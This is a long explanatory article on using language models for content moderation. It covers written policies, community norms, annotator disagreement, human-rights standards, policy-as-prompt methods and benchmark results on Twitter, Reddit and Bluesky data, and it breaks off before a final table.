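# Transparency and Value Alignment in Content Moderation by Language Models

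## What does it mean for a model's moderation decision to be transparent and aligned with values?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and accounts an online platform leaves up, makes less visible or removes. Large platforms receive far more material than people could read, so software screens posts in bulk and human moderators review a small part of them. In recent years that software has come to include large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model can apply a rule written in ordinary English to a post and write out a reason for the decision. This has raised hopes that automated moderation could become easier to understand and closer to the principles that platforms profess. Both hopes are vague until someone specifies what people should be able to see and what the decisions should agree with.

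### From a post to a decision

A moderation decision starts from a post and a moderation policy, which is the written rules for what a platform restricts, with their reasons and exceptions. Sometimes the system also receives context, meaning facts outside the post's text, such as the surrounding thread, who is speaking, or what a new slang word means. The system outputs a label (such as "violates" or "allowed"), often with a score for how likely a violation is. Some systems also output a rationale, which is the reason given for the decision. The platform then applies a consequence, which can range from removing the post to queuing it for human review.

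Suppose a user posts, "'I know where you live.' This is what he sent me last night." The platform bans threats but exempts people who quote a threat to report it. The first sentence is menacing, but the second presents it as a threat the user received. Software that reacts only to the menacing words will remove the post, even if the exemption covers it. Even a careful reader cannot be sure from the post alone that the threat is real, because the thread might show that "he" is a friend joking about a parcel, or that the user made the message up.

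For years platforms relied on trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort posts from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label the examples under a policy, and training then adjusts the program's weights, its internal numbers, to separate the posts marked unsafe from the rest. The classifier never receives the policy itself and has to approximate it from similarities among the labelled posts. If a policy exempts posts that quote a threat in order to report it, but few of the examples do this, the classifier may not learn the exemption, and nobody can check by reading the weights. When the platform changes the policy, it has to train the classifier again. The free service in OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) worked this way, checking text against set categories such as sexual, hateful and violent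 content. OpenAI built those classifiers on its GPT models, so the older design differs from the newer one in when the policy is introduced, and the underlying technology can be much the same.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (15 August 2023) proposed the newer design, in which the model is given the written policy and judges posts directly. Policy experts first write a guideline and label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the policy, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for an ambiguity in the wording, and clarify the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied. With the threat rule, for example, GPT-4 might flag the quoted message because the draft policy bans threats "in any form", and the experts would then see that they had forgotten to write down the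 exemption.

OpenAI claimed that this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported OpenAI's finding that the method made worse decisions than experienced moderators but better ones than lightly trained moderators. OpenAI also warned that training could have introduced biases into the model's judgements, and it wanted people to keep checking them. Under the proposal, a platform may use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model to handle large volumes. If that model does not receive the policy as input, the rule is once again stored in the model's weights.

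Putting the policy in the input makes a system easier to change and gives outsiders something definite to compare its decisions with, but it does not guarantee better decisions. Two years after the GPT-4 proposal, OpenAI released a policy-adaptive model, which takes whatever written policy a developer supplies. OpenAI conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform the model, and that the model was slow and expensive to run on everything.

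Cost explains much about where language models now sit. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by researchers at Google, divide the work into four stages:

- In labelling, models write synthetic examples of new kinds of abuse and label raw posts, which spares safety teams weeks of waiting for human annotators.
- In detection, platforms reserve them for grey areas such as sarcasm and complex harassment, because a large model is too slow and too expensive to run on every post.
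- In review and appeals, they summarise long threads for human moderators and draft explanations for users.
- In auditing, they generate hostile test cases and search past decisions for bias against particular groups.

The survey is a literature review and does not count deployments, although Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, which brought it to wider notice in April 2026, presents its findings as what platforms are running. Some of the survey's evidence comes from neighbouring fields. The labelling results concern media bias and bank customers' queries, and the trial of automated feedback for reviewers took place in academic peer review. OpenAI gives a first-hand account of the layered arrangement it uses for the safety of its own products. Small, fast classifiers flag material in domains such as biology and self-harm, and a slower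 reasoning model then checks what they flag.

### What people can see

Someone who asks a platform to be transparent may want to read its rules, learn why it removed a particular post, or know how often its system makes mistakes. The second version of *The Santa Clara Principles*, drawn up in 2020 and 2021 by fourteen organisations including Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, addresses each of these separately. Under the Principles, companies should publish clear rules with examples of what is and is not allowed. They should send each affected user a notice that names the specific clause and explains how the company detected the content. They should also publish figures, including the accuracy of automated processes, broken down by language and type of content, and the share of appeals that succeed.

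A platform can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose it publishes the threat rule, including the exemption, and then removes the user's post with a notice that reads "violated our community standards". She can read the policy, but she cannot tell whether the system missed the exemption or decided that it did not apply. If the notice quoted the clause and stated that the post "contains a threat", she would know what to contest in an appeal. She still would not know whether her case was isolated or one of thousands, which only figures on the whole system could show. The notice also would not prove that the quoted clause produced the decision, because a model can generate a convincing reason after the fact.

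Aggregate figures can also mislead. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) audited Twitter using 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own hateful-conduct policy, and the researchers checked five months later which tweets were still online. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. The figure fell to 8.6% when counting only account suspensions, which are unambiguously Twitter's doing. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate. Yet Twitter's last transparency report before its sale had presented hate speech as one of the categories on which it acted most. The report and the audit can both be right, because a count of removals doesn't show how many posts the platform should have removed. The audit's sample covers one day, and the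 five months span the company's sale, although excluding accounts that the new owners reinstated made no difference.

### What a decision can agree with

The audit measured Twitter against its own written policy, which is one standard of alignment. At least two others are in common use. A decision can match the judgement of the people concerned, such as the poster, the target or the members of a community. It can also match stated values, which are the written principles that a platform, community or law gives as the purpose of its moderation.

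For the quoted threat as it stands, these mostly coincide. Say the platform has declared that its threat rule exists to protect people from intimidation. Leaving the post up follows the exemption, suits the user who wrote it and serves that purpose. Small changes pull the standards apart:

- Suppose the rule had no exemption. A model that removed the post would apply the policy to the letter and silence the very person the rule exists to protect.
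- Suppose the exemption stands, but the user adds the sender's full name and street address. The threat rule still allows the post, since she is still quoting a threat to report it. The post now exposes somebody else to intimidation.
- Suppose she posts it in a support forum whose members would rather not come across verbatim threats, having received plenty of their own. Neither the platform's policy nor its stated purpose calls for removal, and the members would still want the post hidden.

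A model can also choose the correct label for a bad reason. It might leave the post up because it does not class "I know where you live" as a threat. Nobody would notice the mistake until another user quoted a more explicit threat and the model removed her post.

Most research on moderation by language models measures only how often the models' decisions agree with human ones. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, objects that this assumes a right answer exists when often none does. Decisions can only be checked against those of human moderators, who disagree with each other. He argues that judges disagree too, citing dissenting opinions in 26 of 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over twenty years. He would therefore judge moderation of easy cases by accuracy, speed and openness, and of hard cases by the quality of the reasons and the chance for users to take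 part. His ultimate goal for moderation is legitimacy, which means that people can accept decisions as justified even when they would have decided otherwise.

How much this matters depends on how many cases are hard. Hard cases are rare among all posts but probably common among the posts that a moderator has to think about. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset drawn from the same day on Twitter, three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. But only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so nearly all of that agreement concerns tweets that are clearly not hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues note in the 2026 audit that human annotators agree only moderately at the boundary between hate and non-hate. Huang is right that accuracy cannot settle the hard cases, but his scheme still needs measurement, because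 sorting easy cases from hard ones is itself a classification that somebody has to check.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers score a model against reference labels, which are human decisions they treat as correct for the test. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy according to those labels. Recall is the share of policy-breaking posts that the model flags. A model can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that flags every post has perfect recall, but its precision is low if few posts break the policy. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low.

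Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of posts on which the two sets agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had the same number of flags but placed at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa corrects for the problem with the 93.4% figure, which is that two people who flag a few posts at random will still agree nearly all the time when almost every post is harmless.

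Most of these numbers depend heavily on prevalence, the share of posts that break the policy. For example, a model might catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts. If 2.7% of 10,000 posts break the policy, it catches 243 of the 270 violations and wrongly flags about 487 of the 9,730 harmless posts. Its precision is 243 ÷ 730, or 0.33, so two in three flags are wrong. On a sample split evenly between violations and harmless posts, which a researcher might use to get enough examples of each, the same model's precision is 0.95.

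The table gives all the figures for this imaginary model. The third row uses a hate speech prevalence of 0.29%, the average across languages that Tonneau and colleagues estimated in their audit of Twitter.

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 10,000 posts | Wrong flags per 10,000 posts | Precision | F1 | Kappa | Share of all decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 92.5% |
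| 2.7% | 243 | about 487 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 94.9% |
| 0.29% | about 26 | about 499 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 95.0% |

The model is the same in every row. By the last row, 19 in 20 flags are wrong, even though the share of correct decisions has risen. That share, shown in the last column, is nearly worthless as a measure at low prevalence, since a program that never flagged anything would score 99.7% in the bottom row. F1 scores also depend on prevalence, so they should be reported with it. Kath and colleagues cite F1 scores above 0.75 for GPT-4 on standard benchmarks, but such scores don't apply to a live platform unless the benchmark has a similar mix of posts.

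The gap shows up with real models. HateDay compared publicly available hate-speech detectors and two small language models on different kinds of test data. Average precision, which summarises precision over every possible cut-off for flagging, was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of purpose-built test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on randomly sampled tweets. The rarity of hate speech in random tweets explains only part of the drop. Ordinary tweets also contain a lot of coarse language aimed at no protected group, and much of it scored as high as hate speech did. The language models in that comparison dated from 2024, but the 2026 audit tested GPT-5.1, a far stronger system, without giving it worked examples, and it reached high recall only at very low precision.

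The harm from low precision depends on what the platform does with a flag. In the 2.7% case, a moderator who reviews only the flagged posts reads 730 instead of 10,000 and finds most of the violations. A platform that automatically removes every flagged post takes down 487 harmless ones. Tonneau and colleagues argue for human review of flagged posts, because the trained classifiers they tested ranked posts well even though they classified them badly. About half of all hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. They add that platforms have been cutting human review in favour of automation.

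Both studies of the Twitter data found that some of the harmless posts models flagged quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it. One HateDay example reads "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" The user who reports the threat she received is in the same position. Posts like hers make up so little of any representative sample that a model could misclassify all of them with little effect on its overall precision and recall. Testing whether a system applies the exemption therefore requires collecting posts that quote threats and counting the errors on those alone.

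## Whose values should the decisions match, and can those values be written down?

Testing a model on posts that quote threats shows whether it follows the platform's written exemption, but not everyone accepts that the exemption is the right standard. Some researchers would defer to the community where the post appears, some to the people it affects, and some to human rights principles. All four standards have a strong argument for them, and all are difficult to turn into something a model can apply.

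### The platform's written policy

The argument for the written policy is that people can check it. Users can read it before posting, moderators can cite a clause, and two people who disagree about what a platform should allow can still agree on whether it followed its own rule. OpenAI's method of refining a policy against expert labels relies on this, as does the Santa Clara Principles' recommendation that companies publish rules with examples.

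A rule's wording rarely settles everything. Huang describes a case in which Meta used a rule against "support or praise" for dangerous people to remove a post containing words wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions, objected that the rule neither gave examples of support and praise nor listed the people it covered. Moderators applying such a rule have to supply the missing criteria themselves.

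Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tried to recover unwritten criteria from past moderation decisions on Reddit, where each community, or subreddit, has its own rules and volunteer moderators. For each of 97 subreddits, they trained a classifier on comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and an equal number of other comments. The classifier splits a comment into two pieces at random, scores each piece separately, and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because it learns to score fragments, the researchers could then enter a single phrase and see how strongly it predicts removal. They compared the scores for the same phrases across 60 subreddits.

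Some of the differences make sense only to someone who knows the local rules. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal, probably because the subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team. Other differences are hard to derive from any rule. In r/Games, the names of games and companies predicted removal, and the researchers found that moderators had often removed comments criticising those companies. The word "mod" predicted removal in many subreddits. When the researchers generated 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, 16 of the 60 classifiers flagged every one.

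These scores are correlations, and Kim and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn patterns that moderators never intended as criteria. Their data also make moderators look stricter than they are, because removed comments make up half of the data but only about 5% of comments on Reddit. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments containing "mod". If the 90% comes from this balanced data, it corresponds to a removal rate of about 32% on Reddit, which is far above the usual 5% but still means that most comments mentioning moderators stayed up.

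The study also tested whether written rules or past decisions better predict what moderators remove. ChatGPT's average F1 was 0.70 with only the subreddit's name and 0.68 with the official rules added. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals reached 0.81. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained model scored 0.82. Kim and colleagues suggest that most violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT recognises without the rules, and that the rules leave out much of what moderators look for in the remaining cases. Another possibility is that the rules had changed since 2016, in which case ChatGPT was applying a different policy from the one moderators had used.

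### The community's own norms

If moderators apply unwritten criteria, a platform could treat those criteria as the standard. The argument for doing so is that forums differ in what they welcome, and their members know what is welcome in theirs. A joke that people enjoy in a gaming forum, for example, may be unwelcome in one for historians. However, removals show only what moderators reject, and moderators aren't the whole community.

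*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used members' votes instead. The researchers collected 75,000 comments, posted between May 2016 and February 2017, from 15 subreddits on gaming, science, politics, advice, and questions and answers. Models had to tell valued comments from not-valued ones. A comment counted as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was in the top 5% for its subreddit, and as not valued if its score was below the 70th percentile. The researchers left out the comments in between and used equal numbers of valued and not-valued comments.

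The table shows some of the results. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen comment that isn't valued, so guessing scores 0.5. Fine-tuning means further training on labelled examples, in this case the community's votes. ModernBERT and Gemma-3-4B are far smaller than GPT-4o.

| Model | Information beyond the comment | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
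| ModernBERT, fine-tuned separately for each subreddit | None | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on all 15 together | None | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | None | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | Subreddit description and the comment it replies to | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | None | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Subreddit description and the comment it replies to | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | None | 0.53 |
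| Toxicity detector, treating the least toxic comments as the most valued | None | 0.45 |

With simple prompts, the large models missed over 80% of the valued comments. The researchers examined 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found six kinds. The model dismissed in-jokes as irrelevant, treated short comments as low effort, misread sarcasm, penalised casual swearing, and judged replies unclear when it wasn't shown the comment they answered. It also applied the wrong standard of evidence, for example by favouring comments in r/AskHistorians that sounded authoritative but were factually wrong. A general standard for good comments would not fix these errors, because communities reward different things. In a separate analysis, supportive and polite language was the best predictor of a high score in advice subreddits but was weakly associated with lower scores in gaming subreddits.

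Two features of the test probably make the prompted models look worse than they are. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by upvotes, but half of the test comments were in that group. A model that took the question literally would answer yes about one time in twenty and miss nearly all of the top comments. The prompted models also answered only yes or no, while ModernBERT gave a graded score, which tends to produce a higher AUROC. Neither point explains why Gemma did better than GPT-4o, since Gemma also gave one-word answers. Training on a community's own votes does seem to supply something the prompts lacked.

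That doesn't show that community norms can't be written down, because the prompts contained a subreddit's public description, which is usually brief and includes little about what members find funny or how much evidence they expect. A fuller account might have worked better. A bigger problem with this standard is deciding what counts as the community's view. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on when a comment appears and how many people see it. A community can also upvote abuse of outsiders, in which case matching its norms would mean protecting the abuse.

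### The people affected

Communities also disagree internally, and the usual way of producing training data hides this. Suppose 100 people judge a comment that mocks a minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. Sixteen of those 20 want the comment removed, as do 20 of the other 80. With only 36 votes for removal, a majority vote leaves the comment up, even though most of the people it targets want it removed. A small panel drawn at random usually gives the same result, since the chance of a majority for removal is 30% on a panel of three and 25% on a panel of five. The comment is therefore usually labeled "allowed" in the training data, and a model trained on such labels cannot learn that the targets objected.

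Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Jury Learning* that a system's operator should choose explicitly whose judgements count. Their method keeps every annotator's labels separate and trains a model to predict how each individual would rate a new comment. The operator then specifies a jury, for example one with six of its twelve seats reserved for women. The software repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings, averages them within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. In the earlier example, a jury with six of its twelve seats reserved for the minority would produce an average of 6.3 votes for removal, a narrow majority.

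The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The model used to predict each juror's ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

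The argument for this standard is that platforms already choose whose judgements count when they hire annotators, so they may as well do it openly. But the method gives them no way to decide who should be on the jury. The 14% figure shows that the choice of jurors affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions of how people would judge a comment they never saw.

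Later work has mostly improved the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning on several datasets and trained about twice as fast. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) also accounts for which group a comment targets, because annotators who dislike a group are less likely to label speech against it as hateful. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) combines judgements from language models in an attempt to approximate a mixture of perspectives. This mixture contains only the models' predictions about people, so it needs to be checked against the judgements of actual members of the groups concerned.

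In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) measured how much the composition of a moderation team matters. They used data from 16,221 Americans who had judged 102,463 comments, saying how toxic they found each one and whether they would remove it. They simulated 20-person teams with different compositions, in which one randomly chosen member who had rated a comment decided whether it stayed. They then calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

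Even when teams matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users still got the smallest reductions. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people had to fill about 40% of the seats for users from that group to do as well as other users, or about 70% when five moderators decided by majority vote. With majority voting, Black people had to fill about 60% of the seats for Black users to do as well as White users. The majority-vote figures are less certain because most people had not rated most comments, so Chen and Lee had to estimate the missing judgements. Participants were also giving their own preferences, not applying a platform's rules. Moderators who apply a common policy might differ less, which is an argument for having a written policy.

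### Human rights principles

Human rights principles can protect a user from both the platform and the majority. In a case Huang cites, Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that the comment broke Facebook's rules but overturned the removal because it conflicted with the company's stated values and with international human rights law.

The main difficulty is that rights conflict. Suppose the woman who quoted the threat also posts the sender's name and address. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects her freedom of expression in Article 19 and his privacy in Article 12, and gives no formula for weighing them. A model given only the Declaration has to weigh them by some other standard, and its training has already given it tendencies about which restrictions are acceptable.

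In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) measured how readily eleven models endorse government restrictions on rights. With the help of GPT-4.1, they wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into eight languages, giving 1,152 in all. Another model rated the answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also accepted limits on economic and social rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights, and accepted restrictions more readily during natural disasters than during civil unrest.

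One instruction could override much of this. In English, telling a model to champion government authority over individual rights raised its score by 3.1 points on average, though Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 even with that instruction. The scenarios concern governments, not platforms, so the scores don't predict how often a model would remove a post. But they give reason to doubt that a policy of "respect human rights" would produce the same moderation in every language, unless it also specifies how to weigh one right against another.

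### Can anyone tell in advance which cases are hard?

Huang argues, partly from conflicts like these, that legitimacy should come before accuracy, and that decisions in hard cases should be judged by the reasons given for them and by users' chance to take part. Perfect accuracy would require a single standard of correctness, which on a global platform would impose one set of values on everybody. A system with high average accuracy can also be unfair. If it gets 99.99% of its decisions right but most of the errors fall on one minority, that minority has good reason to reject it.

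Huang lists four things that can make a case hard:

- The facts or context are unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" may be an affectionate remark about an American football fan or, to a Dutch reader, an old wartime slur.
- The rule is vague, as in the Goebbels case.
- Several rules or values apply and conflict. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance.
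- Following the wording would defeat the rule's purpose or some higher principle, as in the "cowardly bot" case.

Good explanations and polite procedures could make people accept bad decisions. Surveys can measure whether users see a decision as legitimate, but not whether they ought to. Huang suggests using language models to sort easy cases from hard ones. A platform could treat a case as hard when the model's reported confidence is low, or when the model and a human moderator disagree.

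*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether this would work. It analyses five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, containing 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove a post or comment. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, which the paper describes as one in seven cases. The share of cases must be smaller, because every disputed case involves at least two actions. The 578,251 actions on disputed cases can cover at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, or 8%. The subreddits were mostly political and had chosen to publish their logs, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

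Many of the disputes were not hard in Huang's sense. Reddit's moderators use simple bots that remove comments containing certain words, and people often reverse these removals. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". It is unclear how many of the disputes this explains. The paper reports that bots took part in 46% of the disputed cases but acted first in over 87% of them, and these figures are difficult to reconcile. By either figure, many disputes arose because a crude filter made a mistake that any reader would spot.

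The researchers then gave six language models the subreddit's name, description and rules, along with the comment, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove it. They treated the last action in the log as correct. The table shows the results for Llama 70B, the best of the six. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this sample.

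| Who acted on the comment | Did their actions conflict? | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People only | No | 0.61 |
| People and bots | Yes | 0.59 |
| People only | Yes | 0.51 |
| At least one bot | No | 0.51 |

When human moderators disagreed, the model did no better than guessing. That supports Huang's view that the text in such cases doesn't contain an answer. But the model did equally badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, and fairly well on cases where people had overruled a bot. A separate measure, which estimates how much a comment's text helps a trained model predict the outcome, showed the same pattern. The cases that are difficult for a model are therefore not the same as the cases that people dispute.

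This counts against using disagreement between a model and a moderator to find hard cases. On this sample, Llama 70B would contradict the final decision in about half of the cases that people disputed, but also in roughly four in ten of those they did not. Most of the cases it sent for closer review would be ordinary decisions. Some of its errors may reflect missing information. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing a whole thread, and the text of those comments may have had nothing to do with the decision.

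The study did not test whether a model's confidence identifies disputes, so Huang's other proposal remains open. A stronger model with access to the thread might also sort cases better. In the logs, "undisputed" often means only that nobody checked the first moderator's decision, so a removed comment that moderators would have disagreed about can be counted as undisputed.

The type of violation helps somewhat in predicting which cases moderators will dispute. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while moderators seldom disagreed about formatting. Alipour and colleagues recommend sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. Moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had served an average of 51 days longer. To find out how often moderators disagree about the remaining cases, a platform would have to show some of them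 to a second moderator who doesn't know the first one's decision.

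## Does putting the written policy in the prompt improve decisions?

A platform can include its written rules in the prompt, the text a language model receives along with the post. In the study by Kim and colleagues, adding each subreddit's official rules to ChatGPT's prompt did not improve its average F1. Tests on newer models with more detailed policies have found a clearer benefit, mostly from the text that explains what each rule covers and exempts.

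### Turning a policy into a prompt

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, use the name "policy-as-prompt" for giving a model the guidelines directly instead of training a classifier on labelled posts. In outline, the platform has to do four things:

1. Rewrite each category of the reviewers' policy as a name and a description that the model can apply.
2. Choose the order and format, such as paragraphs or bullet points, and decide whether to include examples.
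3. Add an instruction that states the task and the answers the model may give.
4. Compare the model's decisions with human labels, and revise the prompt where they differ.

Rewriting a policy for a prompt is difficult because human reviewers bring background knowledge that the policy leaves out, and they can ask when a rule is unclear. A large set of labelled posts also gives some protection against mistakes, since thousands of other labels outweigh one annotator's misreading. But a prompt may state a rule only once, so a single ambiguous phrase can affect every post the rule covers.

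The quoted threat from earlier shows how much depends on what the prompt includes. A platform could write its threat rule in three versions, each adding to the one before:

- With labels only, the prompt reads: "Threat: the post threatens, encourages or promotes harm to others." The words "I know where you live" fit this description, and nothing tells the model to treat a quotation differently.
- With reasons, the prompt adds: "We restrict threats to protect people from intimidation." The model could work out that removing a victim's report protects nobody. It could also conclude that the menacing words will frighten other readers.
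- With exceptions, the prompt adds: "Do not flag a post that quotes a threat in order to report it." The model now only has to judge whether the user is doing that.

The way a policy is presented can affect a model's accuracy even when the content stays the same. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 requests that music platform users had typed to create playlists. Moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as breaking a particular rule. The researchers rewrote the policy with different punctuation, with bullet points and sections, more concisely, more verbosely, and in simple language for annotators. The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the verbose version was the least. Accuracy also changed when they supplied the same policy as plain text or in formats designed for software, such as XML and JSON.

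The repunctuated and concise versions were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they made different mistakes. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy would not see that switching from one to the other would change the outcome for some users.

When the researchers added facts and examples to the policy in stages, rather than just more words, average accuracy rose, though the gain varied by category. This suggests that a longer prompt helps when it adds relevant information missing from the shorter one.

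Palla and colleagues also expect the method to change who makes policy. An engineer who rewords a prompt to improve accuracy may alter the rule without knowing why the policy team wrote it that way. Policy experts need to learn how models respond to wording. They suggest that platforms may employ "AI policy translators" who understand both policy and models.

A related worry is that platforms will choose rules because models can apply them easily. A rule that lets users quote a threat "in order to report it" requires the model to judge their purpose. A platform could replace it with an exemption for anything in quotation marks. The model would apply that exemption more consistently, but people could then send threats without being caught by putting them in quotation marks.

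When a decision goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. The researchers recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. An earlier study shows that the record should include the model's version. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023, its median F1 on Reddit comments fell from 0.68 to 0.53, although the prompts and comments were the same.

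*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) was one of the first large tests of prompting with community rules. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions and rules of 95 subreddits and asked it to judge 1,000 comments from each, half of which moderators had removed. In the median subreddit, precision was 83% but recall was only 40%. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), GPT-3.5 left alone 92% of 600 acceptable Reddit posts but caught only 43% of 144 violations. The researchers had written three quarters of those violations themselves or generated them with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 could spot a banned hypothetical question from the words "what if", but it often missed violations that depended on the writer's stance.

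### Which parts of the policy help?

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran a much more detailed test on recent models that can read both text and images. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. It has four subsets of 1,000 posts each:

- Random posts come from the whole network, in equal numbers for each month from March to December 2025.
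- Moderated posts are ones that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat".
- Near-moderated posts closely resemble the moderated ones but had no label from Bluesky.
- Safe posts come from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies.

Two of the authors judged every post as safe or unsafe, and a third settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. They followed Bluesky's label definitions and rules they had agreed on for difficult cases, such as figurative talk of violence. They saw each post without its thread. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the moderated ones, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones and none of the safe ones.

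The two annotators' kappa was high, at 0.813, but it covers all four subsets together. In the random subset, they initially disagreed on 31 posts, more than the 27 they finally judged unsafe. If each had flagged about 27, their kappa on this subset would have been only about 0.4. No professional moderators took part.

The researchers divided the policy into three parts. "What" briefly defines each label. "Why" contains Bluesky's community guidelines, which set out its principles and the kinds of expression it protects. "How" lists what each label covers and exempts. They compared four prompts: "what" alone, "what" with "why", "what" with "how", and all three.

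Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers assembled the "how" part from other documents. For the labels that Bluesky applies automatically to images, they had Claude Sonnet turn the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier Bluesky uses, into policy points. For "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", which human moderators apply, they borrowed phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

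None of this text settles the case of the quoted threat. The "how" part exempts hyperbole, dark humour and fiction from the threat rule but doesn't mention quotation. The "why" part comes closest to protecting the post, since it welcomes survivors' stories when they are appropriately labelled. However, the same guidelines forbid sharing private communications without authorisation, which the user has done. Adding the reasons to the prompt could therefore protect her post or give the model a new ground for flagging it.

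Adding details ("how") to the prompt helped more reliably than adding reasons ("why"). When added to the labels, reasons raised F1 on random posts for some models, especially those in the Qwen family, while details raised it for every model. With labels alone, models flagged far more posts than the annotators had. The researchers report that details roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Adding reasons to a prompt that already had details slightly increased flagging.

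These gains came from a small number of posts. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the two best open-weight models, about 95% of random posts got the same result under all four prompts. Around 1% were newly flagged when the researchers added the reasons to the prompt, then cleared when they added the details too. When fewer than 3% of posts are unsafe, changes of this size have a large effect on F1.

Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers built the test. Their annotation rules treated untargeted swearing, fictional violence and political criticism as acceptable, and the "how" part of the prompt made very similar exceptions. The detailed prompt therefore gave the models much of what the annotators had agreed on. This is a legitimate use of a prompt, but a platform should expect a smaller gain if the details in its written policy match its moderators' practice less closely.

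### How do the models compare with Bluesky's own system?

Of the models given the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's existing combination of software and human moderators. The paper reports percentages, which are consistent with 24 unsafe posts among the 988 scored, so the table uses those totals to convert them into counts.

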